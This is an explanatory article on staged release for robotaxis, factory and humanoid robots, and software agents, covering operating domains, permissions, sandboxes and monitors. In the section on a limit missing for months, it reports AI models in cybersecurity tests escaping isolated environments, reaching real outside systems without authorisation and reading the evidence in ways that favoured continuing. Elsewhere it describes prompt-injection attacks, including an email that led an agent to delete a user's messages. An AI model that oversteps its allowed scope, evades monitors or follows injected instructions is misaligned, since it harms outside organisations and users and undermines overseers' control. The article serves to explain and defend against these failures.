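# Staged release of self-driving vehicles, robots and software agents

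## What staged release means for machines and for software agents

Staged release means putting a system into use in steps. Each step has limits, which the developer or a regulator loosens only when the system meets set conditions. Makers of self-driving cars have worked this way for years, and some makers of AI software now do too. The limits keep early mistakes few and small. They also give a company time to see how the system behaves among real people before many more depend on it.

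Self-driving cars are a form of embodied AI, which is AI that moves a physical machine such as a vehicle, an industrial robot or a humanoid. A software agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks on computers by using tools, websites and accounts. It might read a person's email, find a free hour and book a meeting room. A general-purpose agent is one that its developer did not build for a single task or setting.

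Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took about ten months to open in San Diego. In November 2025 it was training local first responders and working to expand its permits (Waymo, 2025). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger driving area that month, but Waymo needed a further permission to offer paid rides there. In July 2026 it announced that its driverless trips in the city would at first carry only employees (Waymo, 2026). The California Public Utilities Commission gave the remaining permission on August 14 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026), after staff had asked for more detail on keeping unaccompanied children out of the cars and protecting riders during large disruptions. Members of the public began riding on September 1 (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026). Tens of thousands had signed up, and Waymo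 said it would let them in gradually (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Including these three cities, which opened at the same time, Waymo then had about 4,000 driverless cars across 14 cities (NBC Palm Springs, 2026), so it was repeating steps it had taken elsewhere.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a browser agent in a similar way. Claude for Chrome is an extension that takes actions in the user's browser. According to PPC Land, it launched on August 26, 2025, as a research preview, an early release to limited users that the developer labels as unfinished. Anthropic gave access to 1,000 Max plan subscribers, kept a waitlist for others and planned to widen access as its safety measures improved.

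### Four things a stage can limit

A stage can limit where the system works, what it may do, who may use it, and how much use it gets.

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it has approval to work. For vehicles the formal term is operational design domain, and the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's testing rules, lists area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day among those conditions. An agent's domain might be a list of websites, one folder, or a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computer where mistakes stay contained. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) applies the vehicle term to agents. It proposes that developers define the families of task they intend an agent for, add families of stress such as unfamiliar inputs, attacks and very long tasks, and put each new version through offline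 tests, then a sandbox, then a small live trial. The analogy with vehicles is loose, because an agent has no equivalent of the position a car can compare with the edge of its map, and the content of a web page in the agent's domain may be quite different the next day.

Permissions for a system cover both what it can do and how much it can do without human involvement. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) call the first "agency", which ranges from reasoning over supplied material to changing authoritative records, and the second "autonomy". *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents in companies, combines them into one ladder. The agent starts in a sandbox, then may read and summarise approved information, prepare actions for a human to approve, carry out limited actions itself, and finally run whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. A single ladder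 is easy to follow, but it doesn't show some options, such as giving an agent powerful tools under close supervision or weak tools under none. Companies have fewer options with cars, which must be able to turn and brake to be of any use, so they mostly vary the supervision.

Companies usually open a system to employees first, then to invited customers, then to everyone. The choice of users affects who is at risk and also what the company learns, because employees and enthusiasts know the product and may forgive or work around faults that would cause problems for a newcomer.

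How much use a system gets is its exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in miles, hours, tasks or actions. Companies limit it through the size of a fleet, its hours of service, the number of users or a cap on tasks per day. The arithmetic is simple:

expected harm = exposure × chance of a harmful event per unit of exposure × average damage per event

The other limits mainly reduce the chance of harm and the damage done, and nobody knows either one well at the start. A cap on exposure lowers expected harm even without that knowledge, but it doesn't limit the damage from a single very bad event. It also slows learning. If a thousand people each give an agent ten tasks a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will appear about once a day. With ten users, it would take more than three months on average to appear.

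Regulators can also tighten the limits that a staged release loosens. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, operating domain or hours, or require a person in the car.

### Supervision, failure and evidence

A safety driver is a trained person in the vehicle who watches the system and can take over at once. Driverless operation, which Waymo calls rider-only, means driving with no person in the vehicle responsible for taking over. People may still help from elsewhere. In remote assistance, they answer a query from the machine or suggest a course while the machine keeps control. In teleoperation, they directly control the machine's movements. Under the California DMV draft, anyone who performs real-time steering, braking and acceleration from a distance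 is a remote driver and needs the proper licence for the vehicle.

Software agents are usually supervised through permission prompts, which are requests for the user's approval before the agent acts. The person answering is normally a customer who has not been trained to supervise an agent.

An intervention is any act by which a person stops, corrects or takes over from a system. A disengagement is an intervention that switches a vehicle from automated driving to human control during testing. When a machine cannot safely continue and nobody takes over, it should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked at the roadside. Stopping can still cause harm. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on the roads because the traffic signals had gone out, according to the California State Assembly paper. A software agent that stops halfway through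 moving a set of files can also leave them in a worse state than before it started.

Before loosening a limit, a company may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A system that is safe enough still carries some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Software engineers use a small version of a stage called a canary release, in which they send an update to a small share of users or machines first and watch for faults. If faults appear, they can order a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version or a narrower set of permissions.

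### How the two kinds of system differ

| | Vehicles and robots | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, death, damaged property, blocked roads | Lost money or data, leaked secrets, wrong records; physical harm mostly at second hand |
| Speed of updates | Software can change quickly; vehicles, sites and permits take months | The developer can change the model or its tools for all users within hours |
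| Cost of adding copies | Each needs a machine, a place to park or charge, and upkeep | Each needs only computing power |
| Breadth of tasks | Usually one job, such as driving | Almost anything a person does on a computer |
| Attackers | Occasional, and usually on the spot | Expected, and able to act from anywhere |
| Undoing an action | Impossible after a collision | Easy for a draft, hard for a payment or a sent message |
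| Permission | For robotaxis in California, two state agencies | Mostly the developer's own decision; users then grant access to their accounts |

The cost of making copies slows the release of vehicles but not of software agents. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reports that after California approved Waymo's larger territory, the company said expansion would still take time while it set up depots and charging. Exposure to the vehicles therefore grows slowly even if no one intends it to. A developer can offer an agent to millions of people on the day it decides to, so it has to limit itself if it wants a gradual release.

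Attackers pose a bigger problem for software agents than for cars. In 2023 activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, but each cone stopped only one car and someone had to place it by hand. Agents face prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads are meant to make it act against its user. Anthropic treats every web page an agent visits as a possible route for such an attack, and one malicious page can reach every agent that opens it. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* describes a test in which a malicious email about "mailbox hygiene" got Claude to delete the user's emails.

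An early stage with few incidents may be less reassuring for a software agent than for a robotaxi service. A robotaxi service's popularity does not make the streets more dangerous, but attackers have more reason to study an agent once it has millions of users, so a low rate of successful attacks among the first thousand may not last. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalled predicting, two days before the launch, that the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension "is fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". If he is right, staging can limit the damage but will never produce a version fit for everyone to use.

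### From GPT-2 to agents that act

California allowed driverless cars in stages. The legislature allowed testing with a driver in 2012, the DMV issued rules for it in 2014, and rules for testing and deployment without a driver took effect on April 2, 2018. A company needed a deployment permit before it could charge passengers. By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, six had at some time received one to test without a driver, and three had received one to deploy without a driver. The 2018 rules did not require companies to go through the permits in order. The regulations in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) added that requirement by setting minimum test mileages.

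The best-known early case in software is GPT-2, OpenAI's language model for continuing a piece of text. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), because it feared that people would misuse the full one. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the phrase "staged release" in May. It released a model with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the company left time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

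While OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model, it gave four research institutions access to study disinformation, extremist misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. In August it reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Existing detectors had accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but the company thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. It planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or actual misuse gave it reason to stop.

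GPT-2's staged release was weak, for reasons that have little to do with OpenAI's sincerity. Anyone could download each version and run it anywhere, as often as they liked, so each stage limited only what the model could do. OpenAI could not roll back a release. It named things that might stop it from releasing the next version but set no standard the model had to meet first. The company also could not hold back the technology by itself. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI still followed its original plan, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Some researchers had called the initial caution sensible, and others had called it a publicity stunt. The outcome did not settle that disagreement, because nobody could observe what an immediate full release would have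 done.

Staged release became an issue again with software agents, which can act as well as produce text. GPT-2 produced only text, so a person had to do something with it before it caused harm. An agent logged in to someone's accounts can cause harm directly, through its own error or because an attacker prompted it. But a developer that runs the agent on its own servers keeps controls that OpenAI gave up each time someone downloaded GPT-2. The developer can limit which sites the agent visits, what actions it takes, who can use it and how much, and can later withdraw any permission it has granted.

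In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue that agents should earn autonomy through successive stages of validation, as automated driving did, and that they may get there sooner because digital feedback is faster and physical risk is lower. Feedback is only faster for faults that somebody notices, and a leaked password, unlike a dented car, may go undetected for months. Their history of driving also combines two different routes. Carmakers sold driver assistance to ordinary motorists, who had to supervise it themselves, while robotaxi companies put trained test drivers in the cars. Today's agents look more like driver assistance, since they rely on untrained customers to catch mistakes. The proposal also has little data behind it so far. In a later paper, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026)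 work through an email agent as an example and state that it is not an empirical evaluation.

A practice from vehicles is worth copying for agents if it exists in both fields, serves the same purpose in both, and comes with evidence that it reduces harm. San Diego's robotaxis and Claude for Chrome both had waiting lists, but the lists served different purposes. In San Diego, the list limits the number of trips, and the car meets the same traffic whoever the passenger is. The browser agent's user also supervises it, so the choice of users affects how safe each task is. Evidence that a practice reduces harm is harder to find. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers have. That is a strong result for the cars, but it doesn't show how many crashes there would have been if Waymo had opened each city to everyone on the first day.

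## Setting the first limits: pilot zones for vehicles, permissions for agents

A robotaxi company starts by writing down where and when its cars may drive. California asks for this in the permit application, along with a description of common conditions the cars cannot handle. The California DMV (2021) granted its first robotaxi deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo on the same day, with very different limits. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, could charge for rides on surface streets (not freeways) in parts of San Francisco, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, in weather no worse than light rain and light fog. Streets are emptier at night, and a crash at 30 mph does much less damage than one at 65 mph.

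Waymo's limits were looser from the start, and four years later few remained other than those on where its vehicles could drive. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, sets out the domain that the DMV approved in November 2025.

| Limit | September 2021 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | Much larger areas of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento |
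| Roads | Public roads with limits up to 65 mph | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | Up to 65 mph | All speed limits |
| Weather | Rain and light fog | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Hours | No limit stated | All hours |

Other companies have quite different domains because their products differ. In March 2025 the California DMV listed Mercedes-Benz as cleared for freeways and highways, but only in daytime and at up to 40 mph, while Nuro's delivery vehicles had permission for streets at 25 to 35 mph at any hour. The DMV also sets some limits itself. Its new rules bar certain vehicles from local roads posted at 25 mph or less, except on the way to their operating domain.

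Within the approved domain, Waymo sets narrower limits of its own, which it can change by hour, road feature or weather. It also approves each release for a particular use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) defines the context of an approval as the vehicle and its operating set-up, the domain, the locations and the size of the deployment. By that definition, a version that Waymo has approved for 50 cars in one city needs another review before 500 cars use it in another city.

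A car can check some of these limits much more easily than others. It works out its position by comparing sensor readings with a stored map. The map can also hold road types and speed limits, so the company's software can reject a trip beyond the boundary before the car moves. The map doesn't show fog or ice, so the car has to estimate them from its sensors, or staff have to act on a forecast. Waymo's cars tend to slow down as fog thickens. The company rules out roads with "widespread" snow or ice, but its statement of the domain doesn't define "widespread" with a number. Waymo designs its cars to reach a minimal risk condition if they meet conditions outside their limits. When a trained driver is aboard, the car also alerts the driver, who may take over and continue the trip.

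### Adding freeways

Waymo's weather limits widened without much public notice, though its expansion onto freeways is better documented. In 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission noted that neither Waymo nor Cruise could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain. By March 2025 Waymo was cleared to drive in all rain and fog.

Waymo first spent years driving cars and trucks on freeways with a specialist on board. In *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024), it announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for employees only. Employees and guests later rode on freeways in San Francisco and Los Angeles. According to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), the company began gradually opening freeway trips to the public in all three areas in November 2025. Both California agencies had approved a domain that included freeways by May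 2025, six months earlier, so for a while Waymo kept to a narrower limit than the state required.

A vehicle's record on city streets is only partial evidence of how it will perform on freeways. Waymo says in its January 2026 filing that its published crash comparison uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so a good result there doesn't directly support an extension to faster roads. A car that stops in a city lane is usually a nuisance, but on a freeway it can cause a serious crash. Favarò and colleagues include separate targets for improper stops near high-speed routes.

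By November 2026, Waymo had begun driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), this was because Waymo cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, including three that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car had also appeared to try to bypass a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back traffic. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May.

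The freeway was on the map and inside the approved domain, but a construction zone can appear overnight. A list of road types was too coarse to keep the cars out of conditions they handled badly. A better domain would list active work zones as a separate condition, like ice, but that only helps if the car can recognise a work zone in time.

### What an agent may reach

Permissions limit a software agent much as an operating domain limits a self-driving vehicle. Engineers usually start from least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access required for its task. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it first among ten principles for managing agents in the Singapore Consensus, a report on safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They drew on the practices of leading developers and caution that the evidence for some of the principles is considerably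 more mature than for others.

The simplest such limit is an allowlist, which names the sites or tools an agent may use and excludes the rest, much as a map of approved streets limits where a vehicle may drive. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet, can check every request against the list and reject those that don't match.

Read-only access lets an agent open a calendar or a set of accounts without changing them. The service that holds the records issues a read-only credential and refuses any attempt to write. An agent that can read confidential files can still leak them if it has some way to send text out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

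Spending limits cap the damage from unforeseen faults. The survey includes them among an agent's budgets, which may also cover time, energy and the amount of text the model processes. If the agent has its own account instead of using an employee's, the firm can grant it fewer rights than the employee has, trace its actions in the records, and switch it off without locking anyone out.

Developers often start an agent in a sandbox, the software counterpart of the fence around an industrial robot. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the company's current rules for organisations that test its unreleased models on cybersecurity tasks with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the service that runs the model. Testers keep the keys for that service outside the sandbox. Anthropic also set its own computing clusters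 to block outbound traffic unless someone has allowed it.

Any of these limits can be firm or soft, depending on what enforces it. Suppose a company wants its agent to use only three websites. It can have a proxy reject every other address, or it can write "use only these three sites" in the agent's instructions and leave the whole web open. If the agent makes a mistake or falls for a prompt injection, the proxy still blocks the other sites, while the instruction alone doesn't prevent the agent from loading them. A bank's payment limit, a read-only credential and a network block all hold whatever the model does, provided someone has set them up correctly. Instructions about purpose, tone, which files are relevant or when to stop depend on the model obeying them, as does a spending limit written only in the prompt.

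A developer can have a second model, often called a classifier or monitor, examine each action an agent attempts and block the dangerous ones. The agent cannot simply ignore the block, but the monitor makes mistakes. With permission prompts, a person decides whether to allow the action instead.

### Where the map analogy fails

A software agent has no position on a map, and a single tool can give it access to many people and systems. An agent with an ordinary email account can contact anyone whose address it has. It may also receive password-reset messages for the owner's other accounts, which could give it access to those accounts too.

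The command line, a text interface for running programs, is even harder to limit by blocking commands by name. A firm can forbid the command that deletes files, but an agent that can write and run its own program can delete them another way. Combining permissions can also create risks that each permission alone does not. An agent poses little risk of leaking customer records if it can read them but send nothing, or if it can send messages but read nothing private. If one agent has both abilities, a hidden instruction on a web page may be enough to make it send the records to an outsider.

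A firm can restore a clear boundary by limiting what the agent's tools can reach. It can set its mail server to deliver the agent's messages only to listed addresses, and run the agent's command line in a sandbox that has copies of the necessary files and no network connection. Testers can check these limits as definitively as the boundary of a vehicle's pilot zone. But the limits also make the agent less useful. An agent that researches suppliers has to open sites that nobody listed in advance, and much of a general-purpose agent's value comes from handling requests its users didn't anticipate. The comparison with vehicles therefore works better for agents with narrower jobs.

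Cars have some of the same trouble. An approved freeway can contain a situation the car isn't approved to handle, such as a construction zone, just as an approved website can contain a malicious comment.

### A limit that was missing for months

A network block works only if it is configured correctly, and people may not notice if it is missing. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed such a failure in cybersecurity evaluations that asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but some environments built by an outside partner gave it access.

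Neither company knew until July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment and Anthropic checked its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected the access either.

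That review missed some of the records. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The faulty set-up had therefore gone unnoticed for about half a year, even though Anthropic was running these tests for safety. Nobody had routinely checked whether the connection was open, and an open connection looks the same as a closed one until a model tries to use it.

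The wording of the prompts made the problem worse. "You have no internet access" describes the environment but doesn't prohibit anything. Once that description was false, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks testers to list permitted targets and actions, and to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

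Better instructions would probably have helped, though not equally with every model. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour as it became clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic acknowledges that these simulations may not predict behaviour on real systems, and the models ran without the safeguards it adds to released products. Even so, 30% is far too high to rely on instructions alone.

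Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Both explanations can be true, because the incidents would not have occurred if the network had been closed as intended, and a better-behaved model would have stopped when it found the network open. So far the detailed analysis is Anthropic's own, although METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

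Anthropic said it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Testers must now verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. Before the real runs begin, they should also have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and with no internet connection. They should confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. A monitor given the scope of the exercise should watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond that scope.

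A configuration check would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, where the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a sealed sandbox. It also would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the model then took unauthorised actions. Monitors can cover some of these gaps. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents from July. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers in one of its released products would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

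### An operating domain for an invoice agent

Suppose a workshop with twelve employees receives about 100 supplier invoices a month, and the owner wants an agent to pay the routine ones. A first operating domain might look like this.

| Part of the domain | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay for materials that the firm has ordered and received | Instructions to the model |
| Reading | One mailbox folder for invoices; purchase orders and delivery notes | Read-only credentials |
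| Allowed actions | Record an invoice, match it to an order, schedule a payment for the next working day, draft a reply for a person to send | The agent's own account, which has no other rights |
| Amounts | Up to $1,000 per payment and $3,000 a day, from an account that the owner tops up to $5,000 each Monday | The bank |
| Counterparties | 25 suppliers whose bank details the owner has confirmed by phone | The bank's payee list, which the agent cannot edit |
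| Network | The mail, accounting and banking services only | A proxy |
| Exit conditions | Unknown supplier, changed bank details, amount over the limit, price more than 2% above the order, repeated invoice number, no delivery note | An ordinary checking program |
| Further exit condition | Text in an invoice that tries to give the agent instructions | The model, so the least reliable check |
| Safe stopping state | Invoice on hold, unsent payments cancelled, no retries, owner notified | The accounting and banking services |

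Suppose a timber supplier's invoice for $840 arrives with a note that the supplier has changed banks. Fake notes like this are a common form of fraud. The checking program compares the account number with the one on file, finds a difference and puts the invoice on hold. The owner then calls the supplier on the phone number she already has, not the one on the invoice. If the program had failed, the bank would still have refused to pay an account that wasn't on its list.

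The agent can keep processing other invoices when one is held. It should stop completely if three are held in a day, or if one contains hidden instructions, because the cause may affect everything else in the folder.

Stopping safely takes some care when a payment is under way. If the agent sends a payment order and gets no confirmation, it can't tell whether the money was sent, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. It should mark the payment's status as unknown, leave it alone and ask the owner to check with the bank. The one-day delay on every payment gives her time to cancel a mistaken payment. A supplier may get paid late as a result, so the notice to the owner should include the due date.

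The limits also cap the damage the agent could do. If it misused every permission it had, it could pay out at most $3,000 in a day and $5,000 in a week, all to suppliers the firm knows and could ask for a refund. It could leak little information because it can't browse the web or send email, though it could send a few characters to a supplier in a payment reference.

A dishonest supplier on the list could still add just under 2% to every bill without triggering a check. If the agent pays $4,000 a week, the overcharge would be at most about $80 a week, which the owner may accept in return for fewer false alarms, though a forged delivery note would cost more.

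Before the agent handles a real invoice, the owner or her IT supplier should try to break each limit from the agent's own account. They might try to pay $1 to an unlisted account, schedule a payment of $1,001, open an unrelated website and send an email. Every attempt should fail. They should repeat the test whenever the bank, the accounting software or the agent changes, since any of these could remove a limit without producing an error.

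## Moving robots from fenced cells to shared floors and homes

Factory engineers test a robot on site, with the tools it will use and the job it will do, much as the workshop's owner tests her invoice agent. The work usually falls to an integrator, a firm that buys an arm from a robot maker and builds it into a production line. Suppose an integrator wants an arm to lift 25-pound baskets of metal parts off a press and put them on a conveyor.

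Engineers first assess the risks of the whole installation, including the gripper, the basket, the press, the conveyor and everyone who will clean, repair or unjam them. For each hazard, they estimate how bad an injury could be, how often people come within reach, and whether those people could get out of the way in time. The arm could drop a basket on someone's foot or trap a hand against the conveyor. The arm's maker can't assess either risk in the manual, because it doesn't know what the arm will carry or what will stand next to it.

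The engineers then reduce the risks in a set order. They change the design first, for instance by lowering the conveyor so that the arm never swings a basket at head height. Next they put guards around the remaining hazards, and they use warnings and training for any risk the guards don't remove. A typical guard is a fence with a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. ANSI, the US standards institute, also describes cells with sensors that stop the robot when a person or object enters.

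When first powered, the arm moves slowly, at no more than 250 millimetres a second, while a technician holds a switch half pressed. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard in alarm. Later, the arm runs at full speed with the gate shut and, at first, nothing in the gripper.

Before handover, the integrator tests the protections by opening the gate while the arm is at full speed and timing the stop, pressing every emergency button, and cutting the air supply to see whether the gripper still holds its basket. The factory then receives the results, the maintenance instructions and a list of residual risks, and trains its staff. If the factory later fits another gripper or speeds up the arm, it has to redo the risk assessment for whatever the change affects.

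### ISO 10218 and working without a fence

The main international standard for this work is ISO 10218, whose current edition came out in February 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers and "addresses the robot as an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025). Part 2 is for integrators, and ISO describes it as covering integration, commissioning, operation, maintenance and decommissioning.

*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from the automation supplier KEBA, lists the main changes to the standard. The new edition absorbs an earlier specification on people and robots working together, sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and covers cybersecurity for the first time. Other additions put existing practice in writing. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says that the old edition never stated a safety factor for lifting, although no robot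 maker was known to have had trouble as a result.

A change of wording in the new edition matters more for staged release. Manufacturers used to sell "collaborative robots", which implied that the arm itself was safe near people. The equipment maker IDEC explains that now "only the application can be confirmed and approved as 'collaborative'", and the application includes the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. For example, an arm that is harmless when handing someone a sponge is dangerous when holding a knife, even at the same speed.

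Engineers have two main ways to let people work near a moving robot without a fence. One is to keep a safe distance, using sensors that slow or stop the robot as someone approaches. The robot must be able to stop before the person can reach it, which gives a minimum distance:

distance = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres a second, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the sensors and controller take to react, T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, and B is how far it travels while stopping. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor registers it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

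Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, travelling 0.15 metres as it slows. A person can walk 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the arm stops, and the arm covers 0.1 metres before it begins to brake. With 0.2 metres for C and 0.1 for Z, the total is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.19 metres. If the arm slows to a quarter of that speed and can then stop in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.66 metres. Many systems therefore slow down before they stop. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* describes one that runs an arm at full speed in an empty area, slows it as someone approaches and stops it if they come too close.

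The other way is to limit force, so the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them. The specification that ISO 10218 absorbed sets limits for each part of the body, based largely on when contact becomes painful. For a chest pressed against a fixed surface, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The specification also limits pressure, since a narrow edge does more damage than a padded surface at the same force. The integrator measures both force and pressure on the finished installation. To meet the limits, arms usually have to be light or slow.

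### When cutting the power is dangerous

Both methods depend on the robot being safe once it stops. An arm bolted to the floor has brakes that lock when the power goes off, so an emergency button can stop it safely by cutting the power. A two-legged robot stays upright by making constant small corrections with its motors. If someone cuts its power, it falls and could hit the person who pressed the button.

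A walking robot therefore needs a controlled stop, in which it steps into a stable stance or sits down before the power goes off. That takes longer. If the robot in the calculation needed 1.5 seconds to stop and travelled 0.75 metres while doing so, the minimum distance would rise from 1.19 to about 3.7 metres, which is wider than many factory aisles. A controlled stop also depends on the balance software, which may be what has failed.

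Agility, the Oregon company that makes the humanoid robot Digit, plans to deal with this by giving its next model, Digit 5, an independent safety controller. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that Digit 5 should detect people and avoid them, stop or sit down, depending on the situation. Sitting would be its minimal risk condition. But Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, about twice as much as the current model, so a fall from the same height would release about twice the energy.

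No published standard yet covers such machines. ISO 25785-1 is in preparation for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. Novanta, a component maker in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. A European adoption project began in January 2026. The standard's scope, as described in DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, excludes the hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres and loads such as molten metal, among others.

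Factories may use walking robots in the meantime, but they have to show that the robots are safe without an agreed test to cite. For now, the easiest way to satisfy a regulator is to keep the robots behind a barrier. In the US, the workplace safety regulator applies its general rule on guarding machines. In the EU, a Machinery Regulation that takes effect on January 20, 2027 adds a high-risk category for machines whose safety functions use AI.

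### Where humanoids work now

Most humanoid robots in factories and warehouses do one simple job in one place. Figure, a Californian company, tested its robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Chinese companies have also run trials.

| Robot and site | Period | Task | Reported use | Source of the figures | Separation from workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at GXO's warehouse, Flowery Branch, Georgia | Pilot from late 2023, commercial since June 2024 | Moves totes from mobile robots to conveyors | More than 100,000 totes; three robots | Totes: Agility and GXO; robots: Agility only | Guarded workcell |
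| Digit at Schaeffler's car parts plant, Cheraw, South Carolina | Since early 2025 | Carries 25-pound baskets to a conveyor that feeds a washing machine | Two four-hour shifts a day | Press report | Plexiglass barrier, with a person watching |
| Figure 02 at BMW, Spartanburg | About 11 months, ending in 2025 | Loaded sheet-metal parts for welding | More than 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts | Figure only | Unclear |
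| Two Xiaomi humanoids at its car plant, Beijing | By spring 2026 | Assembly-line trial | No hours given | Press report | Plexiglass enclosure |
| PIABOT G2 at a Chinese factory | One eight-hour trial | Handled a seat-belt component | 2,283 tasks without an error | Unclear | Unclear |

Digit has the longest commercial record, and even that is thin. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) notes that neither Agility nor GXO has published how many totes each robot moves in an hour, or how often a person has to help. If Digit moved 100,000 totes between June 2024 and the end of 2025, the whole site averaged about 260 per working day, or one every two minutes over an eight-hour shift. That average could reflect a slow robot or a fast one that was often idle. Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO, but only "while on-task", which excludes time lost to faults.

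Schaeffler and Agility disagree on how many Digit robots work in Schaeffler's US plants. Schaeffler said three in December 2025 and again in July 2026, while Agility's October slides listed eight, according to Nexithon Technologies. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) repeats Agility's statement that Digit has run for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites. But nine is the number of sites with commitments, and some may not yet have a robot at work. Agility gave the 65,000-hour figure in June, September and November 2026, so it probably dates from the first half of the year.

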